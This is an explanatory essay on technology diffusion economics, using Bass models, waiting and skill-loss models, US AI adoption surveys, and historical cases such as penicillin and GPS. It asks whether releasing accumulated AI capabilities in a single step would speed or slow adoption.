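This result gives no sign that withholding intermediate generations would slow the spread of a single-step release, as it would if each generation taught people how to adopt the next. There is also no sign that a new generation spreads faster just because it is more advanced. Because adoption has generally sped up over time, a later release would spread somewhat faster, but at Van den Bulte's rate two years of secrecy would increase its speed by only about 4%.

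Studies disagree on whether *p* and *q* stay constant across generations. A Purdue University dissertation, *Analysis and quantification of technological cycles in high-technology industries*, used growth models from biology and found that the influence of adopters often differed significantly between successive generations. If so, averages over many products may hide generations that spread unusually fast or slowly.

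### Longer gaps and later launches

A single-step release lengthens the time gap between the versions that the public can buy. Pae and Lehmann (2003) studied such gaps across 45 technologies in 15 industries, ranging from about 2 years for DRAM chips to more than 30 years for steelmaking. The longer the gap, the more slowly people adopted the next technology. Imitation was stronger for the later technologies once adoption had begun, but not enough to make up for the slow start caused by resistance to upgrading.

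This seems to suggest that a single-step release would spread more slowly, but there are two problems with that interpretation. First, steelmakers have to replace enormous plants, which could explain both the long gaps and the slow adoption. Second, Van den Bulte criticised the study, and there is a dispute over whether *p* and *q* only appear to change because some data series cover more years than others.

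Kohli and colleagues measured "incubation time", the period between a product's invention and its first substantial sales, which is closer to a period of secrecy. It averaged 8.3 years for 32 household products sold in the United States. The dishwasher had the longest incubation time, 23 years, and took another 49 years to reach peak sales. The electric knife went on sale in the year it was invented, and its sales peaked two years later. Across the 32 products, those with longer incubation times tended to take longer to get from launch to peak sales (correlation 0.68) and to have a lower *p* (correlation −0.41).

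But Kohli and colleagues explain long incubation mostly by obstacles such as high prices, complexity and missing infrastructure, which continue to slow sales after launch. The early dishwasher, for example, was not a finished product kept in a laboratory for 23 years. A company that chooses to withhold a working AI model may not face these obstacles, and can use the time to remove some of them. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about deliberate delay, although Kohli and colleagues do mention firms that hold a product back to protect their existing sales.

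Peres and colleagues report that, in studies comparing countries, those that get a product later usually adopt it faster and reach takeoff sooner after launch. This is probably because people there can see how it has worked out elsewhere. A company that released its model in one country first might see faster adoption in the others, but it would lose this advantage by releasing the model worldwide in a single step.

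*Optimal Market Entry Timing for Successive Generations of Technological Innovations* (2019) finds that a company should release a new generation of a subscription product immediately or never. For products that customers buy outright, the best release date can fall anywhere within a limited planning period. Most AI companies sell subscriptions, so by this model they have no commercial reason to hold back a finished version for a year before releasing it. The paper's model does not include the reasons for delay given in *AI 2027*, which are the AI's danger and the value of using it for research.

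### A fast start that fades

Most AI users who adopt a new model will stop using an older one for at least some tasks. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2017) studied this kind of replacement using the records of 3.6 million mobile-phone users in northern Europe and data on cars, smartphone apps and scientific fields.

Bass-type models predict that early growth is roughly exponential, with the number of users doubling at regular intervals. Jin and colleagues found that a power law, in which users grow in proportion to time raised to some exponent, described early growth better for 98.6% of 885 handsets, 83.5% of 126 car models and 79.6% of 2,672 apps. With an exponent of 1.5, the number of users grows about 32-fold between day 1 and day 10, but the next 32-fold increase takes until day 100. The number of users therefore multiplies very quickly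 just after release, then grows much more slowly than it would under exponential growth.

Jin and colleagues trace the pattern to three influences on a user's choice of a new handset. Popular handsets attract more users, some handsets are better suited than others to replace a given model, and a handset's appeal weakens in proportion to its age because newer ones keep arriving. The exponent, which sets how steeply a handset's use grows, depends on how inclined users of all other handsets are to switch to it.

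This means a capability jump could speed up diffusion in a way that the Norton-Bass result seems to rule out. A model much better than everything on the market would attract users from all its competitors, so its use would grow more steeply. It might also keep attracting them for longer if rivals had nothing comparable to release. In *AI 2027*, however, rivals have just released models close to OpenBrain's January coder, which would weaken both effects. Even ordinary handsets spread fastest right after launch, so very rapid adoption in the first week is poor evidence that a product will keep spreading unusually fast.

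### What a fitted curve leaves out

Researchers usually estimate *p* and *q* from complete or nearly complete curves. Kohli and colleagues call the Bass model excellent at describing past sales but unreliable for forecasting until several years of data are available. Much of the diffusion of a single-step release might be over before anyone could estimate *p* and *q* from its own sales. Using values from earlier products assumes that the new product will spread as they did, which is the question at issue. The earlier products are also a favourable sample, since Kohli and colleagues, like many others, studied only products that succeeded.

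The models count purchases, subscriptions or units in use, none of which measures depth of use. A law firm that buys ten AI subscriptions for a trial counts the same as one that has rebuilt its work around ten subscriptions. The amount of learning and reorganisation after the purchase can therefore vary widely even if *p* and *q* stay constant, and a rise in *p* could mean only that more firms had started trials.

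The models also omit much of what determines the pace of replacement. The management scholars Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor argue that this pace depends on more than how well the old and new technologies perform. In their account, a new technology may be delayed until other products and services it needs are available, while improvements around the old one prolong its use. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) reproduces the replacement patterns that Adner and Kapoor describe, including a long blockage followed by a sudden change. But it leaves out prices, infrastructure and complementary products, so a similar curve doesn't show that the model captures the cause.

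The largest gap is in the data. Norton and Bass could estimate how one generation of chips replaced another because manufacturers had sold both. If a company builds a series of versions but never releases them, there are no sales to fit, so someone must assume what *p*, *q* and *m* would have been before the equations can describe the versions' effects.

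## Economic models of waiting and of skills tied to older technology

Diffusion curves show the total effect of many buyers' decisions but don't explain why each buyer decides as they do. Economists have also modelled the individual decision, and two mechanisms from those models matter for a single-step release. Firms that expect a better version soon may put off buying the current one, and people who have become good at using an old version lose some of that skill when they switch.

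### Waiting for a better version

In 1976 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that firms judge a new technology partly by what they think will come after it. His essay, which appears in a later collection as *On technological expectations* (1983), explains that a delay that looks irrational may be sensible, because a firm that expects a much better machine in two years doesn't want to still be paying for this year's. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) tested the argument on firms' decisions and found support for it.

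When a firm can't recover what it spends on installing a technology, it benefits from being able to decide later. Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting. It may help explain some very long delays. Steelmakers had the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance, from 1949, but the first big American producer adopted it in 1964, according to Hoppe's survey *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002). By 1980 it accounted for 80% of American capacity. Ulrich Doraszelski, an economist whose work Hoppe covers, argues that firms may have been waiting for the furnace to improve.

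*Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) showed that a firm should buy new technology once its own has fallen far enough behind the best available. It also claimed that faster progress always raises the threshold for buying, but *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations* (Kornish, 1999) found an error in the proof.

Faster progress does raise the threshold in a model by Hagspiel, Huisman and colleagues (2017), in *Disruptive Innovation in a Declining Market*. Better versions arrive at random times, and the firm can buy only once and keeps whatever version it bought. If the profit from its existing product is steady, the firm should wait until the newest version would earn it a yearly profit of

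*π* + *rI* + *g*/*r*

Here *π* is the yearly profit from the existing product, *I* is the cost of installing the new technology and *r* is the interest rate. The last term contains *g*, the yearly increase the firm expects in the profit from the newest version. If technology did not improve, *π* + *rI* would be enough.

For a firm with *π* = $1 million, *I* = $20 million, *r* = 10% and *g* = $0.5 million, the threshold is 1 + 2 + 5 = $8 million a year. If the best AI on sale would earn it $4 million a year, the firm should wait, even though $3 million would be enough if there were no progress.

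Suppose the AI company holds back four years of gains and releases them together, raising the figure from $4 million to $6 million. The firm still waits. It would buy if it expected progress to slow to $0.2 million a year, because the threshold would fall to $5 million. But if it concluded from the jump that progress had sped up to $1 million a year, the threshold would rise to $13 million.

The formula doesn't include the size of each step. A new version every year that adds $0.5 million in value and a new version every four years that adds $2 million give the same *g*, and so the same threshold. Bundling improvements into one release therefore doesn't make anyone more willing to buy unless it changes what they expect next. It can make them buy later, because the gains that would have taken a product over the threshold may not have been released yet.

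Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, model a firm facing a sequence of innovations and find four strategies. The firm can buy every version, skip one and buy a later one, buy an early version and keep it, or wait for a new version and then buy the old one at a discount. Firms that adopt the current version also become better at benefiting from future ones. A single-step release makes every firm skip the intermediate versions, including firms that would have bought them to gain experience.

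### Deploying, piloting or waiting

Few AI customers are permanently stuck with the version they first bought. A chatbot subscriber may get a new model overnight, while a bank that has built its checks and data connections around one model's behaviour may have to redo much of that work to switch to a new one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) includes this difference in a theoretical model of how firms adopt AI. The paper's numbers are invented, and Tewari works at an investment firm that focuses on AI.

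There are two dates. The firm knows today's AI frontier, *m*₀, but not the future one, *M*. It also has a capability of its own, *k*, which covers things like usable data, staff who know the tool and ways of checking its output. Running AI earns *A* × *k* × *m*, where *A* is the economic importance of the task, and full deployment has an unrecoverable cost of *I*. At the first date the firm has three choices:

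- **Deploy.** It pays *I*, starts earning and learns an amount *d* from running the system. Later it captures only a fraction *ρ* of the frontier's improvement. Tewari calls *ρ* modularity.
- **Pilot.** It pays a small cost *p* and earns nothing yet, but its capability rises by *ℓ*. At the second date it sees *M* and decides whether to deploy.
- **Wait.** It pays nothing, learns nothing and decides at the second date.

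Tewari's example sets *A* = 1, *k* = 0.8, *I* = 2 and *m*₀ = 1. A firm that has waited deploys at the second date if 0.8 × *M* exceeds 2, so the frontier has to reach 2.5. A pilot that raises capability by 0.4 lowers the required frontier to about 1.7, but only if what the firm learns still applies when the model changes. Knowing which data the firm may lawfully use, or which cases need human judgement, will still help with the next model, while skill with one model's current interface may not.

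If the future frontier becomes more uncertain but its expected level stays the same, waiting and piloting become more valuable, while the value of deploying now doesn't change. This is because a firm that waits or pilots can decline to deploy if progress disappoints and benefit in full if it doesn't. A company that builds up capability gains in secret probably leaves its customers less sure of what is coming, which would push them towards pilots.

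Modularity works in favour of deploying now. Tewari derives the minimum *ρ* at which immediate deployment beats the alternatives. With the paper's example values, it comes to:

| Expected future frontier (today = 1) | Best alternative to deploying | Share of future improvement the firm must capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Wait | 66% |
| 1.8 | Pilot | 48% |
| 2.4 | Pilot | 73% |

If a firm expects some progress, that favours deploying a modular system, because the firm will share in the gains, but expecting a great deal of progress favours running a pilot. In a continuous-time version of the model without pilots, a firm with twice the capability of another deploys when the frontier is at half the level the other firm would wait for.

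The case for pilots depends heavily on one of the invented numbers. Tewari assumes that a firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment (*ℓ* = 0.4, *d* = 0.2), but acknowledges that firms may learn more from deployment. With an expected frontier of 1.8 and *ρ* = 0.2, the pilot is worth 0.12 and deployment −0.10. If firms learned as much from deployment as from the pilot, deployment would also be worth 0.12 and would be slightly better.

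### When a big jump ends the wait

In Tewari's model, nothing improves after the second date, so a firm that waits knows it will have a pause in which to commit, but real buyers cannot be sure that improvement will pause.

Suppose a single release raises today's frontier from 1 to 2 and Tewari's other numbers stay the same. If buyers expect no further progress, deploying is worth 1.50, a pilot is worth 0.26 and waiting is worth 0, so they deploy. If they are sure the frontier will double again by the second date, and deploying now would let them capture none of that improvement, deploying is still worth 1.50 but a pilot is worth 2.54. They would deploy at once only if they could still capture at least 55% of the next improvement.

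A bigger jump wouldn't lead buyers to deploy sooner if they always expected another doubling. But if they expected a further gain of some fixed size, they would deploy once the frontier reached nearly twice that gain. So buyers can expect progress to continue and still deploy, but they need to think that the next improvement will be small compared with what they can already buy, or that they will get most of it without paying to install the system again.

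Roche (2007), in *Technology Adoption under Uncertain Innovation Progress*, finds that firms upgrade when the gap between their technology and the best one is large and a better one is unlikely to appear soon. In this model, it is never best to buy a state-of-the-art technology on its release, because research advances continuously and a new record is a sign that the next one is near. Firms in Hagspiel and colleagues' model may buy on release day because progress arrives in random jumps, and one jump doesn't help predict the next.

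Roche's assumption seems to fit the *AI 2027* scenario better, because OpenBrain is still making rapid progress in private when it launches Agent-3-mini. A customer who knew this would have good reason to delay any expensive integration, but not a monthly subscription.

Secrecy also affects what buyers do before the release. In Balcer and Lippman's model, firms revise their expectations as time passes without an innovation, and may buy a technology they had earlier turned down. After a long silence from AI companies, some firms could therefore conclude that progress had stalled and commit to an old AI system shortly before a far better one came out. A leak about the secret system could have the opposite effect, since Hoppe reports that in Balcer and Lippman's model, the announcement of a new discovery can delay adoption of the current technology.

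Competition shortens the wait when the first adopter can take business from its rivals, because each firm then has a reason to move before the others. Tewari allows for this by subtracting a cost of delay from the value of waiting and piloting, but doesn't model how rivals respond to one another.

### Skills that belong to one version

Even a firm with no reason to wait for a better product may be reluctant to give up what its staff know about the old one. Economists use the term "vintage human capital" for skills that are useful only with a particular generation of technology. In *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1991), each technology requires its own skills. Experienced workers and trainees on the same technology make each other more productive, so newcomers keep joining an old technology that has plenty of experts. As a result, a technology's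 use peaks some time after it appears. Faster technological change moves skilled workers towards newer technologies and so speeds up diffusion, whereas in the waiting models it often slows diffusion.

Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, model one user deciding when to upgrade. The user improves with practice, but only up to a limit on any one technology, so long-run growth requires switching. The user loses some expertise with each switch, and loses more when the jump in technology is larger. The prospect of this loss can keep the user on the old technology permanently.

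Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, present the model in a form that suits numerical examples. Each period, the user chooses a setting, such as how closely to check a tool's output. The best setting has a stable part, which the user can learn, and a random part that nobody can predict. Let *x* be the variance of the user's beliefs about the stable part, so that *x* = 0 means complete mastery. If the random part has a variance of 0.3, the user's expected output on version 1 is 0.7 − *x*.

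The next version multiplies output by *γ*, but the user's uncertainty becomes *αx* + *s*. The new version brings fresh uncertainty, *s*, and *α* measures how much the user's knowledge of the old version, or ignorance of it, still matters. A user who cares only about this period's output switches if

*γ*(0.7 − *αx* − *s*) > 0.7 − *x*

Karp and Lee use *α* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.25 in their simulations, with *γ* as high as 1.5. With those numbers, take an expert with *x* = 0.05 and a novice with *x* = 0.45:

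| | Stays on version 1 | Moves to version 2 | Moves straight to version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's output | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Novice's output | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

When version 2 comes out, only the novice switches. The expert would be almost twice as productive as the novice on version 2, but has more to lose by leaving version 1. If version 3 follows one period later, the novice can switch again and produce 0.81, more than anyone can ever produce with version 1. Karp and Lee suggest that something like this happened after the Second World War, when industries in Europe and Japan rebuilt with the latest equipment and eventually overtook established industries elsewhere.

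The last column shows how a large jump could speed up adoption. The expert refuses to upgrade by one version but agrees to upgrade by two, because the larger gain outweighs the larger loss of skill.

### Would skipping a version speed up adoption?

The expert's choice doesn't yet show an advantage for single-step release. Under a gradual release, the expert could skip version 2 and move to version 3 the day it came out, which is the same day as under a single-step release. Withholding version 2 affects only people who would have used it.

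In this example, the novice is the same as before, and version 3 comes out after three periods. Under gradual release, version 2 is on sale from the start. Under single-step release, version 2 never goes on sale, and the novice spends the three periods getting better at version 1. The table compares Karp and Lee's pair of values with an invented pair in which knowledge of the old version matters more.

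| | Old knowledge matters less (*α* = 0.5, *s* = 0.25) | Old knowledge matters more (*α* = 0.9, *s* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual release | Moves to version 2 at once and never to version 3 | Moves to version 3 one period after its launch |
| Single-step release | Moves to version 3 at its launch | Moves to version 3 nine periods after its launch |

With Karp and Lee's values, skipping a version speeds up adoption. After three periods of practice, the gradual user is too good at version 2 to give it up, while the other user has only version 1 to give up and switches to version 3. In this sense, a single-step release spares people habits they would have to unlearn. But the effect depends on timing. If version 3 had come out after two periods, the gradual user would have been less skilled at version 2 and would have switched too.

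With the second pair of values, the same release policy delays adoption by eight periods. Version 2 would have prepared the user for version 3, because most of what the user learned on it would have applied to version 3.

The effect of a very long jump depends mostly on whether the loss of know-how levels off. With *α* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.25, a user's uncertainty never rises above 0.5 however many versions they skip, so output stays positive and even the best expert would switch for a long enough jump. With *α* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2, uncertainty rises towards 2, and someone who skipped five versions would have negative output at first. An AI model that understood ordinary requests and asked when it was unsure might keep the loss small however long the jump. One that worked alone for weeks might require new supervision skills that nobody could have practised on a chatbot.

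Both results also assume shortsighted users. In the left-hand column, the gradual user stays on version 2 because switching would cut this period's output from 0.93 to 0.92. But a period later, that user would produce 1.24 on version 3 and only 0.95 on version 2, so anyone who gave the future much weight would switch. Karp and Lee prove that forward-looking firms upgrade at every skill level where shortsighted firms do, and usually at other levels too. If firms are patient enough, experts no longer get stuck on older technology. The same objection applies to the right-hand column, where the user who puts off version 3 for nine periods gives up large gains to avoid a bad start.

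The initial shortfall in output doesn't depend on how patient users are. With Karp and Lee's values, a user who moved to version 3 on launch day without having used version 2 would produce 25% less than one who had used it, and with the other values, 30% less. In this model, missing out on gradual learning can make people adopt the new version earlier or later, but it lowers what they get from it at first. How large these effects are for AI depends on how much experience with one AI model carries over to the next, which experiments can measure.

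### Learning from people who already know

The user in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model learns alone, but firms can also hire people who have already worked with a technology. Hobler (2025), in *Worker Mobility and the Diffusion of Radical Technologies*, uses LinkedIn records to study this in the spread of predictive AI (which forecasts and classifies) among American firms. When a firm first adopted AI, its excess probability of hiring from a firm that already used AI, compared with one that didn't, jumped by 15%. New adopters at first favored experienced hires over junior ones, which suggests they wanted practical knowledge of how to make the technology work as well as technical training.

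Hobler then fits a model to these patterns, which assumes that know-how carries over only partly from the old technology to the new and that workers and firms learn from each other. In the model, AI takes about 3 years to reach 5% of firms and 12 years to reach half. Nearly every firm would adopt AI if it could get an experienced worker, but these workers are scarce early on, and 95% of adoption happens through outside hiring. With European-style labour markets, where people change jobs less often, AI takes about 20 years to reach half of firms.

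Under gradual release, firms adopting the final version could hire people who had used the earlier ones. Hobler's model therefore suggests that any technology that needs specialists would spread more slowly at first if it were released in a single step. Predictive AI in the 2010s needed specialists, but a chatbot that office staff can use unaided mostly doesn't. If a model could do the specialists' work itself, a shortage of specialists would slow adoption even less.

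Firms also learn by watching one another. Hoppe describes models in which the first adopter reveals how good a technology really is, so each firm would rather another went first. A single-step release gives firms more reason to wait for others to try the technology than a gradual release, in which users of earlier versions would already have settled some of the doubts.

Training could also become a bottleneck if everyone needs it at once. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models workers who lose their jobs to AI and must go through a retraining system with limited places, so the number finishing doesn't rise in proportion to the number arriving. In the model, when the time AI takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use falls from 14.6 years to 4.4, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%. The model takes the speed of adoption as given,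 so it doesn't show the queue for retraining slowing adoption. But a firm that needed to retrain its staff before using a new system would face the same queue before it could adopt.

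## Long-run adoption records and current figures for AI

The most widely used figure for how fast past technologies spread comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

This isn't the time until half of all firms or households use a technology. It runs from invention to the year a country starts using it. Few countries recorded that year, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from later totals, such as tonnes of shipping or numbers of PCs. In their model, use of a technology grows very quickly just after it arrives and then settles into a steady trend. If it arrives in year *T*, the extra growth in year *t* is proportional to

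1 / (*t* − *T*)

The extra growth is therefore ten times as high 5 years after arrival as it is 50 years after. A country where growth in use is still slowing sharply probably got the technology recently. American use of steam and motor ships was already growing slowly in the early records, which implies that the ships arrived in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. The same method gives arrival dates of 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

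The method fails when the records are noisy or start too late. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft leaves about a third of its 1,278 country-technology pairs out of the averages because their dates were very uncertain or well before the invention. The draft's average lag is slightly higher, at 47 years, and its median is 35.

The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption fell by 4.3 years with each later decade of invention. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, whereas PCs and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn note that it can't continue forever.

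Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Cotton spindles took 117 years, the internet 6 and 4G mobile networks 2. But some recent technologies had long lags, including solar power at 56 years and electric cars at 37.

The 4G figure overstates adoption because it counts everyone within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The 4G timeline also starts at the commercial launch in Norway in 2009, whereas the solar power timeline starts with a laboratory cell in 1954. Part of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from starting at a later stage of development.

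### Arrival and depth of use

A technology can arrive early in a country and still be little used there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) separates when a technology arrives from how much it is used. On a graph of use over time, late arrival moves a country's curve to the right, while shallow use moves it down. A country with shallow use stays below the others even after decades with the technology.

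The 2017 version of the paper covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was 1.1% shorter in non-Western countries and 0.8% shorter in Western ones, so the gap in arrival times narrowed. But non-Western countries used technologies about half as intensively as Western ones on average, and this shortfall was larger for newer technologies. Comin and Mestieri conclude that the difference in intensity of use, rather than late arrival, accounts for the growing income gap between the two groups in the twentieth century.

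However, the historical record doesn't show why depth of adoption lagged. Comin and Mestieri's measure combines causes ranging from taxes to a shortage of roads for cars, and they don't try to separate them.

### Electrified factories

American factories show the same gap within one country between a technology's first use and its extensive use. Steam engines still provided about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1900. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors provided about 78%, according to Devine (1983). Devine considers this shift perhaps the most rapid and complete change of energy source in the period.

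The economic historian Paul David traced the delay to existing factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) summarises and extends his account. Older factories distributed power through heavy shafts and belts. Replacing a plant that still worked was unprofitable, so owners often just added electric motors, each turning a shaft that drove a group of machines.

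The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and owners could alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

In 1919, electricity already supplied just over half of manufacturing's power, but productivity had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Over the next ten years, electricity's share rose to nearly 80% and productivity grew by more than 5% a year. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. A count of factories with electric motors would have missed most of this change.

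David and Wright credit other changes besides the redesigned factories. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, as utilities built large power stations and escaped regulation by town governments. Wages rose sharply once mass immigration from Europe ended, and the 1920s were a good time to invest. A much better motor in 1900 might have persuaded some owners to scrap working plants sooner, but utilities would still have had to build the power stations.

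### What the AI figures count

Estimates of AI use in the United States range from 8% to 78%, mostly because they count different things. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three surveys. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The Real-Time Population Survey, from Bick, Blandin and Deming, covers individuals' use of generative AI. The Survey of Business Uncertainty covers executives and gives more weight to firms with more employees. Allen also cites a Gallup survey of workers.

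The newest Census figure here comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart by the consultancy Kent Applied. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives the employment-weighted version. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI. Its data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers may not be typical of American firms.

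| What the figure counts | Source | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Census Bureau | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Census Bureau | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Businesses that pay for AI | FRED Blog | Sept 2026 | Over 50% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | Real-Time Population Survey | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who use it daily | Real-Time Population Survey | Nov 2025 | 12% |
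| Workers who use AI daily | Gallup | Mid-2025 | 8% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI | Survey of Business Uncertainty | Nov 2025 | 78% |

Firm size explains much of the variation in adoption figures. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, so they largely determine the Census figure. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% used AI by October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

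More workers now use generative AI, but those who use it are no more likely to use it daily. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of workers using generative AI rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025, and the share using it daily rose from 9% to 12%. Daily users made up about 29% of all users in both years.

Time spent using AI and its effects on firms were also small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares firms' answers to a Census question about jobs in two survey rounds. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% of firms reported that AI had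 not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Two years later, when far more firms used AI, the share was 95.7%.

### Does adoption speed up after a major release?

AI models became much more capable during 2025 and 2026. If capability jumps speed up adoption, these series should rise faster after major releases. The clearest example is in the payments data, which jumped after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and then rose steadily, as FRED Blog reports. The Census series can't be used to check this jump because it starts in September 2023, when 3.7% of firms used AI.

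The evidence from 2025 is mixed. Growth in the Census series slowed in the second quarter. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and between August and November use among workers grew faster than in any earlier quarter of the Real-Time Population Survey. But the survey had run for little more than a year, and a single quarter of faster growth could have many causes.

Census figures from before and after mid-November 2025 are not directly comparable because the Bureau changed its question. It had asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". Poleg's *Firms using AI* notes that on 17 November it began asking about use in any business function. The reported share rose from about 10% to about 18%. Google released Gemini 3, a major new model, on 18 November, so the survey could not have separated any immediate effect on adoption from the effect of the new question.

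Growth rates before and after the break are easier to compare than levels. On a simple S-shaped curve, the odds of use (users divided by non-users) grow at a constant rate until the market is nearly full. Allen's figures imply the odds grew by about 75% in the year to September 2025. Between November 2025 and early October 2026, the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, which means the odds grew at about 65% a year. More firms adopted AI in the second period, but no more than an S-curve would predict.

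AI adoption may have sped up during 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. The share therefore rose by roughly three points at most in the six months after the new question began, then by four or five in the next five months, reaching 24.6% by early October. Firms' own forecasts also suggest a speed-up, because adoption roughly matched them at first and later exceeded them. Late in 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. The early October share was above the 20–23% that firms had forecast between December and May.

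This is weak evidence that a release caused the change. Companies released several strong models in 2026, and prices, advertising and software vendors adding AI to their products could also have contributed. The survey is also too imprecise to date the change closely. With about 20,000 responses each time and a share near 20%, random error alone is about half a percentage point either way, which is more than the share normally rises in two weeks. Each firm answers only once every 12 weeks, so successive results come from different firms.

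Surveys of this kind count only adopters, as the Bass model does, so even a perfect one would not show the effect of a capability jump that mainly led existing users to use AI more.

### How short a lag would be surprising?

Fink and colleagues' estimates show what lag to expect from the historical trend alone. Across their sample, the typical lag in years for a technology is about

77 × e^(−0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820))

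The formula gives a lag of 32 years for a technology invented in 1900 and about 8 years for one invented in 2022. A lag of 8 years would therefore be normal for a technology invented in 2022, even though it is far shorter than Comin and Hobijn's average of 45 years.

Individual technologies often fall far from the trend. The formula gives a lag of almost 13 years for the internet, which took 6, and about 17 for solar power, which took 56. An AI model with half the expected lag would be no more unusual than the internet, which was not released all at once.

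A short adoption lag after a capability jump would therefore not show that the jump caused the faster spread. The historical lags also measure how long a technology took to reach a country, and any cloud-based AI service can reach almost every country within months, however capable it is. A better baseline would be the spread of the last few ordinary AI releases before the jump, measured with the same survey questions and counting both how many people used the models and how much work they gave them.

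## Historical cases of technologies that matured in secret or military programmes

Averages over many technologies include both those that companies sold as soon as they could and a few that governments developed in secret or held back for military reasons. Penicillin, the satellite navigation system GPS, nuclear power and public-key cryptography are in the second group. They are closer than most technologies to a capability built in private and then released, though each differs from a single-step release in some important way. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied a larger and less famous set of about 11,200 inventions that the US Patent Office ordered into secrecy during the Second World War and then released almost all at once.

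### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered the antibacterial effect of *Penicillium* mould in 1928, but until the early 1940s chemists couldn't make enough penicillin for even one clinical trial. The drug was so scarce that doctors recovered it from patients' urine and reused it, according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*. In 1941 Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, who had been developing the drug at Oxford, went to the United States for help with production.

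The American penicillin programme ran partly in secret. The government made companies license their patents to it, and two federal agencies brought together more than twenty drug firms. According to the biographical article *Alexander Fleming*, production sped up greatly because the participants freely exchanged technical information.

The firms also had a head start. American companies already grew moulds in large vats to make citric acid, and Pfizer had done so since 1919, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*. In March 1944 Pfizer began making penicillin in a former ice factory in Brooklyn, using 14 tanks of 9,000 gallons each, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*.

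American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 1,600 billion in 1944 and about 7,000 billion in 1945. HistoryNet reports that the army started using the drug in spring 1943 and took 85% of output in 1944. By mid-1944 manufacturers had doubled the civilian supply and were shipping to 1,000 more hospitals, according to TIME's *Penicillin Production*. Ordinary pharmacies could sell penicillin from 15 March 1945.

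After that, civilian use seems to have grown very quickly. Bangladesh Post's *Penicillin WWII and commercial production* puts American output in 1949 at 133,229 billion units, about 19 times the 1945 figure. That is roughly nine doses of 100,000 units for every American, up from half a dose in 1945, although Americans used less than this because companies exported some of the output. A dose cost $20 in 1943 and less than ten cents by 1949.

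Limited supply was the main reason patients had to wait for penicillin. Doctors, hospitals and pharmacies already existed, and doctors had been prescribing sulfa drugs, an earlier kind of antibacterial, since the 1930s, so little else delayed its use once factories could make enough. A cloud-based AI model doesn't need new factories for each user, but it does need computing power. A company short of computing power might have to ration a new model, or charge a high price, until it could build more data centres.

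Penicillin is a poor test of what happens when nobody outside the developer has used a product. By the time it reached pharmacies, army doctors had been using it for almost two years and many civilian hospitals for months. From that use, doctors had learned which infections it cured and how much to give.

### GPS

GPS satellites broadcast signals from which a receiver can calculate its position. Until May 2000 the US military added error to the civilian signal so that enemies couldn't use the system to guide weapons. This policy, called Selective Availability, withheld accuracy that the system could already provide.

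The US military stopped adding error to civilian GPS signals just after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. At a reference station in Kentucky, the radius containing 95% of position readings shrank from 45.0 metres to 6.3 metres, a sevenfold improvement. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* shows that the change took a minute or two at stations from Alaska to Antarctica.

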